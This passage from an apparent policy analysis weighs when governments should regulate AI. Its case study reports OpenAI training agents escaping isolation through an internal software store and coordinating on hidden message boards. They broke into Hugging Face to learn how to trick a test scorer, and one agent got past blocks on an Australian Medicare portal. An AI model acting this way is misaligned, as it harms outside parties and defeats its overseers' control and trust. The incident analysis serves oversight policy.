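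The weak point is the assumption that the rival is ready to deploy and will. If it isn't ready, waiting postpones the danger and gives researchers time to improve on 80 percent. Tan contrasts his result with a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which the players choose before the race begins and mutual restraint can last if the harm from a disaster exceeds the advantage of being first. This is a reason to introduce measures before each side assumes the other will launch.

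Compute monitoring and audits could show a leader that its rival is far behind, so that the leader can take more time over safety. But near the end of the race, a company or country that learned from the same information that it was about to lose might launch an unsafe system in a last attempt to win. Tan makes this argument in words, and the equations contain no uncertainty about a rival's progress, so it is a plausible warning, not a result of the model. The argument applies only to information that rivals can see, so a confidential report to a domestic office would neither reassure nor alarm a foreign rival.

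Tan proposes sharing the prize to remedy the final sprint. In the example, the loser would have to receive about 48 percent of it for the rivals to wait as long as society would want. Tan also considers requiring the deployer to post a deposit, which it would forfeit if it deployed without a safety certificate. But the deposit would have to be twice each player's loss from the catastrophe, which he admits nobody could pay.

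Companies that worry about safety may race harder. If a developer believes that its own AGI has an 80 percent chance of being safe and its rival's only 70 percent, deploying first cuts the chance of a loss of 500 by 10 percentage points, which adds another 50 to the expected benefit of being first. Independent audits could weaken this motive if they showed that the rival was just as careful.

### After the AI laws in Europe and the United States

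The EU's AI Act became law in August 2024, and its duties on general-purpose models began a year later. Private AI investment in the EU and Britain together had already fallen by 14 percent in 2023, while US investment rose by 22 percent, according to Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2024*. Some investors may have been anticipating the Act, which the European Commission had proposed in 2021. But the European figure includes Britain, where the Act doesn't apply, and investment in China fell by 44 percent in the same year.

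Large investments also continued after the duties began. In September 2025, the French developer Mistral raised €1.7 billion in a round led by ASML, a Dutch maker of chip-manufacturing equipment. The Act didn't prevent this investment, but it may have changed how much Mistral raised.

Companies have delayed or withheld AI products in Europe, mostly citing laws other than the AI Act. Google opened its chatbot Bard to American and British users in March 2023 but to EU users only in July, after questions from the Irish data-protection regulator. Apple blamed the Digital Markets Act, a competition law, when it held back its AI features, which reached European iPhones about five months after American ones. In July 2024, Meta said it would withhold its next image-and-text models from the EU. Axios reported that Meta's concern was data-protection law, not the AI Act. These are the companies' own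 explanations, and all three had reasons to want looser rules.

None of this identifies the effect of the AI Act. Researchers would need to compare affected companies with similar ones that the Act doesn't affect, which are hard to find because it applies across the EU and to foreign companies that sell there. Parts of the Act also have not yet taken effect. Choi and colleagues mention a proposal to delay some duties until 2027, and The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that a delay for high-risk uses had become law.

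The American state laws are too recent to have produced much evidence. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, during an investment boom that would hide any modest effect. New York's RAISE Act, a similar law on frontier models, takes effect in January 2027, so any effect in 2026 could only come from companies anticipating it. Winter and Bullock pointed out that these laws mainly require companies to publish the kind of safety policies they were already publishing, so a large effect would be surprising.

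The clearest case of relocation is Uber's move of self-driving car tests from California to Arizona. In December 2016, Uber began testing in San Francisco without a state permit, arguing that it didn't need one because a driver supervised each car. The permit cost $150 and required holders to report crashes and each time a driver took over. California cancelled the registration of Uber's 16 cars, and the company sent them to Arizona the next day. Uber got a permit and returned to California in March 2017, but it kept testing in Arizona, where one of its cars killed a pedestrian a year later.

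Uber evidently left because it objected to the oversight, not because of the permit's price, and its move shifted the danger to another state's roads. But about 20 other companies already held the same permit. A fleet of 16 cars is also easier to move than a data centre, although a developer that rents its computers can move a training run without moving any machines.

Users can get around the withdrawal of an AI service. In March 2023, Italy's data-protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data through ChatGPT, and OpenAI blocked access from Italy for about a month. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, used hourly data on more than 8,000 people to compare Italian programmers with others in Europe. The Italians' output fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered, while the use of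 tools for bypassing internet blocks increased.

### Data-protection law and venture investment

The best measurements come from an analogous case, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the EU began to apply in May 2018. Jia, Jin and Wagman (2021), in *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation on Technology Venture Investment*, compared funding for young European technology companies with funding for American ones before and after that date. If funding for both groups would otherwise have changed in the same way, any new gap between them is the effect of the law. In an early version of the study, the number of weekly deals in the EU fell by 17.6 percent relative to the United States, and the average deal shrank by 39.6 percent.

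The American companies are an imperfect comparison group. The GDPR also binds American companies that serve European customers, so some of them may have lost funding too, which would make the study understate the effect. The study would overstate the effect if American venture funding grew faster in 2018 for unrelated reasons. Garrett Johnson's review *Economic Research on Privacy Regulation* (2022) lists the lack of a suitable control group among the main difficulties in studying the GDPR, along with uneven compliance and enforcement. The venture funding study also covers only the GDPR's first months, when investors may have postponed deals that they later made. *GDPR and the Localness of Venture Investment*, by the same three economists, reports a larger decline where investors were far from the companies they funded, which suggests that unfamiliar rules deter distant investors most.

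Other studies reached similar conclusions. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) followed 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. It attributed the exit of about a third of the available apps to the law and found that the number of new apps fell by half. *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer and colleagues, 2024) used records from a large cloud-computing provider and found that, two years after the law took effect, European firms stored 26 percent less data and did 15 percent less computing than comparable American firms.

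The last result is the most relevant to AI, because it measures computing directly and shows that a law can reduce it. But the GDPR restricts what millions of organisations may do with personal data, and breaking it can cost a company 4 percent of its worldwide revenue. A reporting duty on a few frontier developers doesn't restrict what they build. The studies therefore suggest that broad, costly duties discourage small and new companies, but they don't estimate how much a reporting rule would reduce frontier development.

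### Oversight that attracts investment

Some forms of oversight can attract investment. In 2016, Britain's financial regulator opened a "sandbox", in which selected companies could test new products on real customers under supervision. *Inside the Regulatory Sandbox* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2020) found that companies raised about 15 percent more capital after entering than companies that had not entered, and that their chance of raising any capital rose by half. Some of the difference may reflect the regulator's selection of promising companies, although Cornelli and colleagues reduced this problem by comparing groups that entered at different times. An AI developer that opens itself to a respected auditor may similarly find it easier to attract investors.

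Clear technical guidance can also speed up a launch. Stern (2017), in *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty*, examined approvals of high-risk medical devices in the United States. The first device of its type took about seven months, or 34 percent, longer to win approval than later ones. Novel technology explained little of the difference. Approval became faster once the regulator had published objective guidelines for a device type. Small companies were less likely to introduce the first device of a type, perhaps because they could least afford the delay.

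AI developers in most places don't need approval before a launch, so a standard can't save them time in the same way. It could still shorten negotiations with cautious customers such as hospitals and banks, which have to decide for themselves what counts as adequate testing.

| Measure | Likely response | Evidence | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute reporting | Little change in the amount of frontier development; some relocation if the duty depends on where training takes place | The US government's estimate of 333 hours a year per company; Uber's move to Arizona; no measured effect on AI investment | Moderate that large developers won't slow down much; low on how many would move |
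| Audit access | Later launches if an audit has to come first; more investment in companies that pass; perhaps a final sprint if rivals learn that they are losing | The British sandbox study, by analogy; models of racing that nobody has tested on AI companies | Low, because these effects pull in different directions |
| Standards | Faster deployment if they are clear; fewer small companies if they are expensive; possibly less safety if they are weak and bind only specialists | Medical-device approvals and data-protection law, by analogy; the security and backfire models | Moderate that clarity speeds up deployment and high costs deter small companies; low on the overall effect |

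## Whether waiting brings information, and how long each measure takes

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" in which acting on AI too early may entrench measures that don't work, while waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed. The severity of this dilemma depends on where information about AI harms comes from and how long a government needs to turn it into a working measure.

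### Learning from time and learning from use

The gradual adoption that Acemoglu and Lensman recommended relies on passive learning, which Gans calls "lab learning" because researchers could find the harm without anyone using the technology. He contrasts it with learning by doing, where people discover harms only through use, and wider use makes the harms more likely to appear.

His model has two periods. In an example with invented figures, full adoption of a technology brings a benefit of 10 in each period, with a 30 percent chance that it also does damage of 40 in each. Adopting it in the first period loses 2 on average but reveals whether the technology is harmful. Society can then stop using it if it is, and otherwise gains another 10 in the second period, so the average gain over both periods is 5. A government that holds the technology back gains and learns nothing, and faces the same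 choice later. Full adoption is worthwhile as an experiment if the chance of harm is below 40 percent, whereas the limit would be 25 percent if adoption revealed nothing.

Under lab learning, the government gains nothing from the early loss because the information arrives anyway. It should then wait whenever the chance of harm is above 25 percent.

The case for adoption is weaker if society can't reverse it. With a 30 percent chance of harm, the best choice is then not to adopt at all. With a 26 percent chance, the technology would lose money on average if the government learned nothing from using it, but it's worth adopting at just under half of full scale in order to learn. With a 20 percent chance, a government that expected to learn nothing would adopt fully at once, while one that learns from use should start at two-thirds because it can't undo adoption later.

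Damage in this model grows in proportion to use, so a small trial can do only a little harm. This assumption is reasonable for most of the harms Gans has in mind, such as lost jobs and misinformation, but not for a single system that could cause a catastrophe. In *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024), Gans recommended small experiments that reveal harms early enough to limit the damage. He also thinks laboratory tests are least informative where people change their behaviour in response to AI. For example, a social media algorithm may look harmless in a short test but have wider effects once millions of people use it.

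Some information about a technology requires both use and time. Koh and Sanguanmoo allow for side effects that become visible only after enough time, however widely people use the technology, so even a large trial can be too short to reveal them.

### What a pilot adds to waiting

A pilot is a way to learn from use at limited cost. In Tewari's model of firms adopting AI, a firm that waits finds out for free how good next year's technology is, but it doesn't gain the skill to choose tasks for it, prepare the data or check the results.

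In Tewari's illustrative example, today's technology has a level of 1. Full deployment next year would be profitable at a level of 2.5 for a firm that has only waited, but at about 1.7 for one that has run a pilot. If the expected level is 1.8, the pilot is worth 0.117 and waiting 0.014. Immediate deployment loses 0.098 if the installed system can absorb only a fifth of later progress, but gains 0.358 if it can absorb four-fifths. A firm should also be willing to pay more for a pilot when progress is faster, because the skills it gains will apply to a better technology.

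By analogy, rapid AI progress is a reason for a government to train auditors now, as long as what they learn still applies to the next model. Experience tracing an incident through a company's records will probably still apply, but a test designed around one model's weaknesses may not. Tewari also recommends deciding in advance which results would move a pilot to full deployment and which would end it.

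A government can learn from Gans's experiment whether there is a harm, and Tewari's pilot gives it people who can act on the answer. Two incidents in 2026 show why a government may need both, and why neither theory covers every case. In each incident, the harm came from a developer's internal testing, so the evidence existed before the public had adopted anything, but only the developer had it.

### The attack on Hugging Face

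The first signs came two months before the attack. According to OpenAI's technical report, an agent in a training run on 8 May had a task it couldn't complete without the internet. It tried to break into Artifactory, the internal store from which agents downloaded software. Within days, other agents were leaving each other notes there, and by 26 May some had used a flaw in Artifactory to get onto the internet. An internal team noticed some of this at about the same time.

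On 27 June, a security alert led OpenAI's staff to agents that were using the store as a message board during a hacking test. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. A week later the store crashed, and staff found that agents had gained administrator control of it. They blocked the routes the agents had used, and hacking tests resumed on 7 July, before the incident managers understood what the message board meant. The next day, agents built a new message board, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face.

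The public learned of this in stages. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was responsible (The Record, *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*). OpenAI linked its agents to the break-in on 20 July, when passwords and keys in their files turned out to match ones that Hugging Face had already replaced. It published its first statement the next day and promised a technical report (OpenAI, 2026). Hugging Face released a detailed reconstruction on 27 July, and OpenAI published a brief update on 29 July. Forlini (2026) contrasts the two in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*.

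Dubach notes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that Hugging Face later had to correct even the detailed account, changing the reported duration of the attack, the description of the datasets and the account of which third parties were involved. A reporting rule should therefore ask for a quick first notice and allow corrections, because a company that has to be certain before it reports will report late.

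OpenAI revealed the events of May and June in its technical report on 26 August, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) drew attention to them the same day. The agents had also broken into OpenAI's own systems and read 956 stored secrets. Outsiders could not have discovered the early warnings by waiting, because the evidence was in OpenAI's internal records.

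### What outside access added

OpenAI agreed on 29 July to an outside investigation by the evaluator METR, and the investigators started work on its premises that evening. In six days there, three people found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack on Hugging Face, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Earlier accounts had suggested one or two agents, according to Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

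The investigators also interpreted the agents' motive differently. OpenAI wrote in its technical report that the agents had tried to cheat by finding solutions online. METR concluded that they attacked mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, so that agents with impossible tasks could trick it into passing them. Hiding the answers would prevent agents from stealing them but not from tricking the scorer.

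OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR pointed out that this set was incomplete, OpenAI provided 1,196 transcripts of agents that had used the main message board. METR could then check that it had nearly all the relevant activity. An auditor who accepted the first set would have seen less than a quarter of the transcripts OpenAI could provide.

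The investigators' access was strictly limited. They agreed not to examine the incidents in May, the later break-in at OpenAI, the company's safeguards or its plans to fix them. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, although METR stated that, apart from redactions it described, nothing important to its conclusions was missing. METR could not run the model that had led the attack. The transcripts were so long that METR relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of them. That model had taken part in the attack, and METR could not rule out that it had lied.

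METR also admitted that it knew while writing and editing its report that the findings might discourage companies from inviting investigators again. It stood by its conclusions. A legal right of access would remove this pressure. A commenter on the LessWrong version of the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, suggested requiring developers to let in independent investigators after any incident above a set severity. A full inquiry would take longer than six days. METR thinks that one covering how the behaviour arose in training could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

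### The Australian Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent got past the blocks on a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. Unlike Hugging Face, the Australian government did not notice the intrusion. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that the agent was looking up public spending on medicines for an internal test. It saw unpublished statistics and the names of internal files. According to Hindustan Times' *Australia says OpenAI agent breached Medicare health data portal*, the site held no individual medical or bank records, but the agent's activity may also have affected three other government health websites.

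| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 18 June | The agent gains access to the portal |
| August | OpenAI finds the access while reviewing its models' behaviour |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal |
| 15 September | Services Australia reports the incident to the national cyber security centre |
| 23 September | The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announces it |

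OpenAI therefore took 84 days to tell the government. It noticed the access sometime in August, after 44 to 74 days, and said it spent the remaining 10 to 40 days checking the facts.

The government also lost time. OpenAI had written to a public mailbox, which Albanese called unacceptable, and Services Australia took another five days to alert the cyber security centre. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report* says the prime minister's office heard only on the weekend before the announcement. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) cites emails and texts showing delays in Canberra. An office that expects such reports and knows whom to call would have helped, even without a new duty on developers.

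*OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that Albanese ordered an urgent review, which will inform legislation on AI standards. The government learned something by waiting, but only because OpenAI searched its records and chose to report what it found. Both incidents became known through voluntary disclosure, so we can't tell from them how many others remain unknown.

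### What reporting and audits would have changed

A requirement to report large training runs would not have revealed either incident, because the number of chips in use doesn't show whether an agent has broken into a website.

A duty to report incidents might have helped, depending on which incidents it covered. If developers had to report only damage to outsiders, OpenAI's duty over Hugging Face would have begun on 20 July, when it made the connection, just one day before it published the news. If they also had to report agents that reached the internet without permission, the government could have heard in late May, more than six weeks before the attack. But OpenAI might not have reported anything then, because its staff had seen some of the evidence without grasping its importance.

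In the Medicare case, a reporting deadline could have shortened only the second part of the delay, after OpenAI noticed the access. The first part lasted six to ten weeks. New York's RAISE Act will require developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours. Under a similar rule, with the 72 hours counted from the discovery, the Australian government would have learned of the access 7 to 37 days earlier. It's also doubtful that a law written for catastrophic risks would cover an intrusion that exposed only statistics and file names.

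Audits might have detected the problem earlier. An auditor with access to security alerts in June could have asked why agents were passing notes and whether anybody with authority to stop the test had been told. But an auditor who only has the right to look can't stop a test, and outsiders might have made the same mistake as the on-call staff.

Auditors cannot realistically read every transcript. METR used about $400,000 worth of computing on roughly 1,300 transcripts, or about $300 each. At that rate, a million transcripts would cost $300 million. Most would be shorter and cheaper to read than METR's, but auditors would still have to rely on samples, which could easily miss a single visit to a statistics website. They would probably achieve more by checking how quickly the developer searches its own records and who receives the alerts.

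A standard requiring a record of when each action happened would help investigators, and it would work equally well for this year's models and next year's. OpenAI's transcripts had no times for individual actions, and the company told METR that it couldn't reconstruct them in the time available. METR had to work out approximate times before it could establish what had happened when.

### How long the measures take

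A government that learns something useful still needs time to act on it. The table gives the main dates for recent American and European laws. By December 2026, only California's law and the EU's duties on general-purpose models were in operation.

| Measure | Proposal and adoption | Start of operation | Time from adoption to start |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53: published safety policies and incident reports | Introduced January 2025, signed September 2025 | January 2026 | 3 months |
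| New York's RAISE Act: safety policies and incident reports | Introduced March 2025, signed December 2025 | January 2027 | 12 months |
| EU AI Act: duties on general-purpose models | Proposed April 2021, adopted May 2024 | August 2025 | 14 months |
| EU AI Act: power to enforce those duties | Same act | August 2026 | 26 months |
| EU AI Act: duties on high-risk systems | Same act, with a postponement proposed in November 2025 | December 2027 and August 2028, instead of August 2026 and August 2027 | 42 and 50 months |
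| EU technical standards for high-risk systems | Requested May 2023 | Due April 2025, later aimed at late 2026 | About 43 months from the request, if the later target holds |
| Illinois's SB 315: independent audits of frontier developers | Bill of the 2025–26 legislative session | Audits from 2028 | At least 12 months, even counting from December 2026 |

These intervals include time that legislators gave companies to prepare, so they are not the shortest possible. The two state laws were quick partly because they required little new work from large developers. The interval before adoption can be much longer. The European Commission's 2021 draft contained no specific duties for general-purpose models, and legislators added them during the negotiations. Those duties took effect more than four years after the draft, and the Commission could not enforce them until more than five years after it.

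The standards caused the longest delay. The EU's high-risk duties apply to uses such as hiring and medical devices, and companies were expecting technical standards to explain how to comply. The standards committees missed their deadline, and the EU postponed the duties. The postponement became law on 27 July 2026, six days before the first duties were due to begin. A government that makes a duty depend on an unfinished standard should expect the duty to be late too.

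Action can be much faster when no new law is needed and the experts already exist. METR began its Hugging Face investigation on the day it reached an agreement with OpenAI. Its team was working at Anthropic about a month after Anthropic promised to admit outside evaluators. Britain announced a taskforce on advanced AI in April 2023, turned it into an institute in November and published the institute's first test results in May 2024, 13 months after the announcement. Most of a government's lead time for audits is therefore spent passing laws and finding people. After that, arranging access may take only days.

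### How far AI moves in the meantime

The usual measure of the pace of AI is the length of the tasks a model can complete, based on how long a skilled person would need. Bengio and colleagues report that by early 2026 AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks of about half an hour, up from less than ten minutes a year earlier. Task length therefore at least tripled in a year, which means it doubled in less than eight months on average.

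METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) measures the length of task that a model completes half the time. It estimates that this length has doubled every 89 days since 2024, every 131 days since 2023 and about every 196 days since 2019. Several later estimates of the doubling time are around four months, including one of 4.2 months from Britain's AI Security Institute, which uses an 80 percent success rate.

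| Doubling time | Increase in task length over 12 months | Increase over 24 months |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 17 times | About 290 times |
| 4 months | 8 times | 64 times |
| 196 days | 4 times | 13 times |

If the length of tasks that the best models can handle doubles every four months, it will double six times during a 24-month lead time. Models that can handle two-hour tasks when legislators commission a test could handle 128-hour tasks, or more than three working weeks of work, by the time the test becomes compulsory. Even at the slowest of these rates, they could handle 26-hour tasks by then.

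These figures have serious limits. The tasks are mostly in software and similar fields, where computers can check the result, and a model that succeeds half the time is not reliable enough for most work. A 64-fold increase in task length also doesn't mean 64 times as much danger. The agent that entered the Medicare portal was doing ordinary research. And no one can be sure the trend will continue for another two years.

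The measure, one of the best-known in the field, also stopped distinguishing between the strongest models within about four months of being revised. METR released the revised set of tasks in January 2026, and by May it was warning that results above 16 hours were unreliable because the set had too few long tasks. A government that wrote such a test into law would have to replace it before most of the laws in the table had taken effect.

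Long lead times also raise the chance of being too late. In the earlier numerical example, waiting became worse than staging once that chance exceeded one third. If we assume, for illustration, a 2 percent chance each month that a dangerous model appears, a lead time of about 20 months would raise the chance of being too late to about one third.

### What a government gains and loses by waiting

For compute reporting, governments that wait will learn something about where to set the threshold, because new models show how much can be done with a given amount of computing. They will learn very little about the training runs themselves, since only the developers have the figures. They will also lose the baseline they need to find out whether a later, stricter rule drives training abroad, because officials can't go back and record how much training took place at home before it. A simple reporting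 duty can begin within 3 to 12 months of becoming law, or about one to three doublings at the four-month rate, so a late start does less damage here than for measures that take longer to build.

Governments would learn less by waiting on audits than on any other measure. The most useful evidence on Hugging Face was in transcripts that outsiders could read only with OpenAI's permission, and METR learned which transcripts it needed by working with an incomplete set. Waiting also delays the training of auditors. The one good reason to wait briefly before fixing the details of a legal right of access is that the evaluators who entered OpenAI in late 2026 are testing different terms, and governments could learn from their experience which restrictions matter most. Apollo Research's four months there should end around March 2027. A government can recruit its own auditors in the meantime.

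Whether waiting helps a government set standards depends on what the standards cover. Waiting brings information about which tests of dangerous abilities work, but that information won't necessarily improve with time. Bengio and colleagues warn that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so reliable testing before release has become harder. A government that waits for a settled test may therefore wait indefinitely. Standards for recording agents' actions, or for whom a developer should contact after an incident, depend much less on what the next model can do. Delaying those standards further would mainly lead to more incidents with incomplete records.

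## Which commitments can be undone

A government takes less risk by acting early if it can undo its mistakes, and less by waiting if private developers do nothing in the meantime that it can't undo. Some commitments, whether made by governments or developers, have much greater lasting effects than others after they are stopped.

| Commitment | What can stop quickly | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Public spending | Salaries, grants and computing contracts | Little, once the staff take their skills elsewhere |
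| Legal duties | An executive order, with one signature; a statute only through a new law | Companies' reporting systems, and any secrets that leaked |
| Technical standards | The government's endorsement | Products, contracts and other laws that refer to the standard |
| Private data centres | New purchases, and some uses of installed chips | Buildings, power lines and debts |
| Released models | Access to a model on the developer's own computers | Every copy of the weights that other people have downloaded |

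### Does private construction remove public choices?

*Before the Stack Hardens*, a 2026 working paper, argues that governments should secure their bargaining power while companies are still building the infrastructure for AI. It judges public action by whether the public can still observe, audit, revise or leave an arrangement after the main commitments are made. If private construction removes those abilities, a government loses options by waiting.

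The argument is weakest for chips. According to *Money turning into pixels*, a Chicago Booth article, faster chips displace the current ones every two or three years, and nobody yet knows what a used one is worth. If companies used each chip for three years and doubled their purchases every year, a government condition on new chips, such as keeping a record of their use, would cover 57 percent of the chips in use after one year and 86 percent after two.

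A government can sometimes change the terms for installed chips too. In November 2026, BIS issued a rule on foreign data centres that rent out American chips, to prevent companies from getting around export restrictions by using computers in third countries (BIS, 2026). A data centre may now need permission if it starts providing more than a set amount of computing to companies based in China or certain other countries, even if it installed the chips before the rule (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026). The limit is roughly the capacity of 760 Nvidia H100 chips. The rule took effect on 19 November, so there is no record of enforcement yet. It also depends on American control over chip exports, and most governments have no comparable control.

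Debt may last longer than the hardware. *The AI Infrastructure Debt Complex* argues that a growing part of AI construction relies on loans backed by long-term contracts and expected income as well as current earnings. If lenders lose confidence in those contracts, valuations fall and companies can borrow less. The Chicago Booth article adds that one institution may hold technology shares, infrastructure funds and property debt that all depend on demand for AI. A strict limit on AI could therefore cause losses for many savers, giving them a reason to oppose it, while a reporting duty costs too little to have this effect.

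Customers can also become dependent. *The AI Infrastructure Revenue Gap* (Kshirsagar and Chen, 2026) describes how alliances such as Microsoft and OpenAI's can use low prices to win business customers, who will later find it expensive to leave. But AI as Normal Technology's *Up the Stack* says that switching between models is still cheap, and predicts that lock-in will grow if AI companies sell more of the software built on top of their models. Customer lock-in is therefore still mostly a forecast.

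Private construction therefore does little to stop a government from demanding reports or audits later, but it means more people would lose from a limit. The working paper's argument is stronger for a government's own contracts. A health service that signs a ten-year agreement without the right to audit its supplier may have to pay for that right later.

Releasing a model's weights is the clearest example of a commitment that can't be undone, because nobody can withdraw weights that other people have copied. In 2023, Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA model to approved researchers, and somebody leaked them within about a week. Meta asked websites to take them down but could not delete the copies on people's own machines. A developer can, however, withdraw a model that runs on its own computers. *The Great Segmentation*, a blog post by the investor Tunguz, reports that Anthropic's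 Fable 5 was unavailable outside the United States from mid-June to 1 July 2026 after an export order.

### How the United States started and stopped compute reporting

President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 told the Commerce Department to require reports from developers of powerful models and owners of large computing clusters. On 26 January 2024, the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sent a mandatory survey to the companies it had identified. On 11 September, it proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports. According to the Federal Register, the rule would have covered training runs of more than 10²⁶ operations, including those of American companies' foreign branches.

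The public had until 11 October to comment on the proposed reporting rule. BIS had not issued a final rule by 20 January 2025, when President Trump revoked the order. That September, Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews Replacement for AI Diffusion Rule, New Tech Controls* (2025) published an official list of planned rules that still included the reporting rule at its final stage. In April 2026, Winter and Bullock described the rule as abandoned and thought a replacement unlikely. They also write that the government had collected information under the proposed rule, but a proposed rule is not binding, and the mandatory information came from the survey.

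BIS found it harder to remove a rule it had already adopted. In the last week of Biden's presidency, it issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a new global licensing regime for exports of advanced AI chips (Jenner & Block, *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*). Companies were due to comply from 15 May 2025, but two days earlier the Commerce Department announced that it was rescinding the rule (BIS, *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule*, 2025).

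But BIS did not formally rescind the Diffusion Rule until November 2026, 18 months after the announcement, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). Congress's audit office concluded that a blanket decision not to enforce a rule can itself count as a rule that an agency has to submit to Congress. The law firm Pillsbury advised exporters to keep checking their transactions against the Diffusion Rule as a precaution. During those 18 months, cautious companies still had some of the costs of complying with a rule that BIS was not enforcing.

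### What survived the reversal

The survey answers are probably still in the government's files. The Defense Production Act generally forbids officials to publish them, so outsiders can't tell whether anyone has used them. The answers also describe the industry at only one date, and BIS believed in 2024 that its threshold was above virtually every model then in use. If BIS had adopted the rule in time for the April 2025 deadline, it would have received seven rounds of reports by October 2026. Officials can't go back and collect companies' plans as they would have reported them at the time.

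The government kept some skills. In November 2023 the Commerce Department announced an institute to test AI models, which the Trump administration kept but renamed CAISI in June 2025. BIS already had staff who surveyed other industries, and the law that allows such surveys is still in force. But BIS officials never got the practice that Winter and Bullock hoped they would gain from handling regular reports on today's models.

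The order's effect on what companies do is harder to establish. Frontier developers still publish safety policies, but some did so before the order, and California and New York now require it. The order's threshold of 10²⁶ operations has lasted better, since California's SB 53 uses the same figure to define a frontier model. A future government could also reuse the draft rule and the objections to it, including the advice not to collect trade secrets by email.

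A limited form of compute reporting has since returned through export law. The November 2026 rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. Recipients with American headquarters are exempt but must report every month, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). These reports will cover the companies' chips in those countries, but the rule doesn't require reports on training runs in the United States.

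This rule may change too, since BIS is accepting comments on it until 19 January 2027. In March 2026, the Commerce Department withdrew a draft rule that would have required American approval for AI chip exports to anywhere in the world, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026).

### The price of flexible policy

After so many changes, a company has good reason to wait before spending money on anything that depends on public policy. *Providing Certainty* (Choi, Schlom and Zhu, 2026) uses a simple example to work out what it costs a government to overcome that reluctance.

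Suppose a company can spend 6 on a secure facility for auditors that earns it 1 in each of two periods. To break even, the company needs government support worth 4, which could be a subsidy or public spending that makes the facility more useful. Each unit of support will cost the government either 1 or 2, with equal probability, depending on the state of the public finances. The government promises in advance how much support it will give at each cost. The company can then invest immediately or wait until the second period, when it will learn the actual cost.

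| Promise | Support if public costs are low | Support if they are high | Average support | Expected public cost | Company's gain from investing at once | Company's gain from waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheapest | 8 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Enough to prevent waiting | 5 | 3 | 4 | 5.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Complete certainty | 4 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 0 | 0 |

The ideal policy would give all the support when it is cheap, but a company would then do better to wait. It could invest only if costs turned out to be low, and would gain 8 + 1 − 6 = 3 in that case. Waiting is therefore worth 1.5 on average, while investing at once is worth nothing.

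To prevent this, the government has to offer more support in the high-cost case. Compared with waiting, investing at once earns the company an extra 1 if costs are low and loses it 4, minus any support it gets, if costs are high. Support of 3 cuts that loss to 1, so the possible gain and loss balance. The government can then reduce its support in the low-cost case to 5. Average support is still 4, but more of it comes when support is expensive to provide, so the expected public cost rises from 4 to 5.5, though the company is no better off. The government does not need to offer complete certainty by promising the same support in both cases, which would cost 6.

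The government could avoid the extra cost by paying only companies that invest early. The promise of 8 and 0 would then work, because a company that waited would get nothing. Choi, Schlom and Zhu show that the government would have to know when a company invested, not just whether it did. An inspector could easily check when one of a few frontier developers built a secure facility, but it would be much harder to establish when a company improved its safety training.

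The model assumes that the government keeps its promise. Suppose instead that a new government might cancel all the support before the second period. Compared with waiting to find out, investing immediately leaves the company 1 better off if the support survives and 4 worse off if it doesn't. The company is better off waiting if the chance of cancellation is above 20 percent. Offering more money wouldn't help, because a company that waited would receive the same increase. Control of the White House changed party in 2017, 2021 and 2025, so a 20 percent chance of cancellation is plausible.

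When companies have to prepare for a policy, whether they believe the government will keep its promise can matter more than how generous the promise is. A reporting duty depends less on promises because companies must comply while it is in force, but they may do only the minimum if they expect it to be repealed.

### When a government cannot refuse to help

A government may also break its promises even if the same party stays in power. In 1977 the economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott gave the example of a floodplain where it would be best if nobody built houses. The government says it won't build levees there. But people know that once enough houses exist, protecting them will be worth the cost, so they build anyway, and the government then builds the levees. Koh and Sanguanmoo's speed limit avoids this kind of problem, which is called time inconsistency.

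Ouazad and Kahn (2025), in *Time Consistent Infrastructure Investments*, tried to estimate how much this matters. They studied the levees that army engineers built under the US Flood Control Act of 1936, which protected about 5 percent of the country's land. Using census data for small neighbourhoods from 1940 to 2010, they compared places just inside and just outside the protected areas, before and after construction. House prices rose in the protected areas relative to the others, and the Black share of the population fell. Whether population density appeared to rise or fall depended on the method of estimation.

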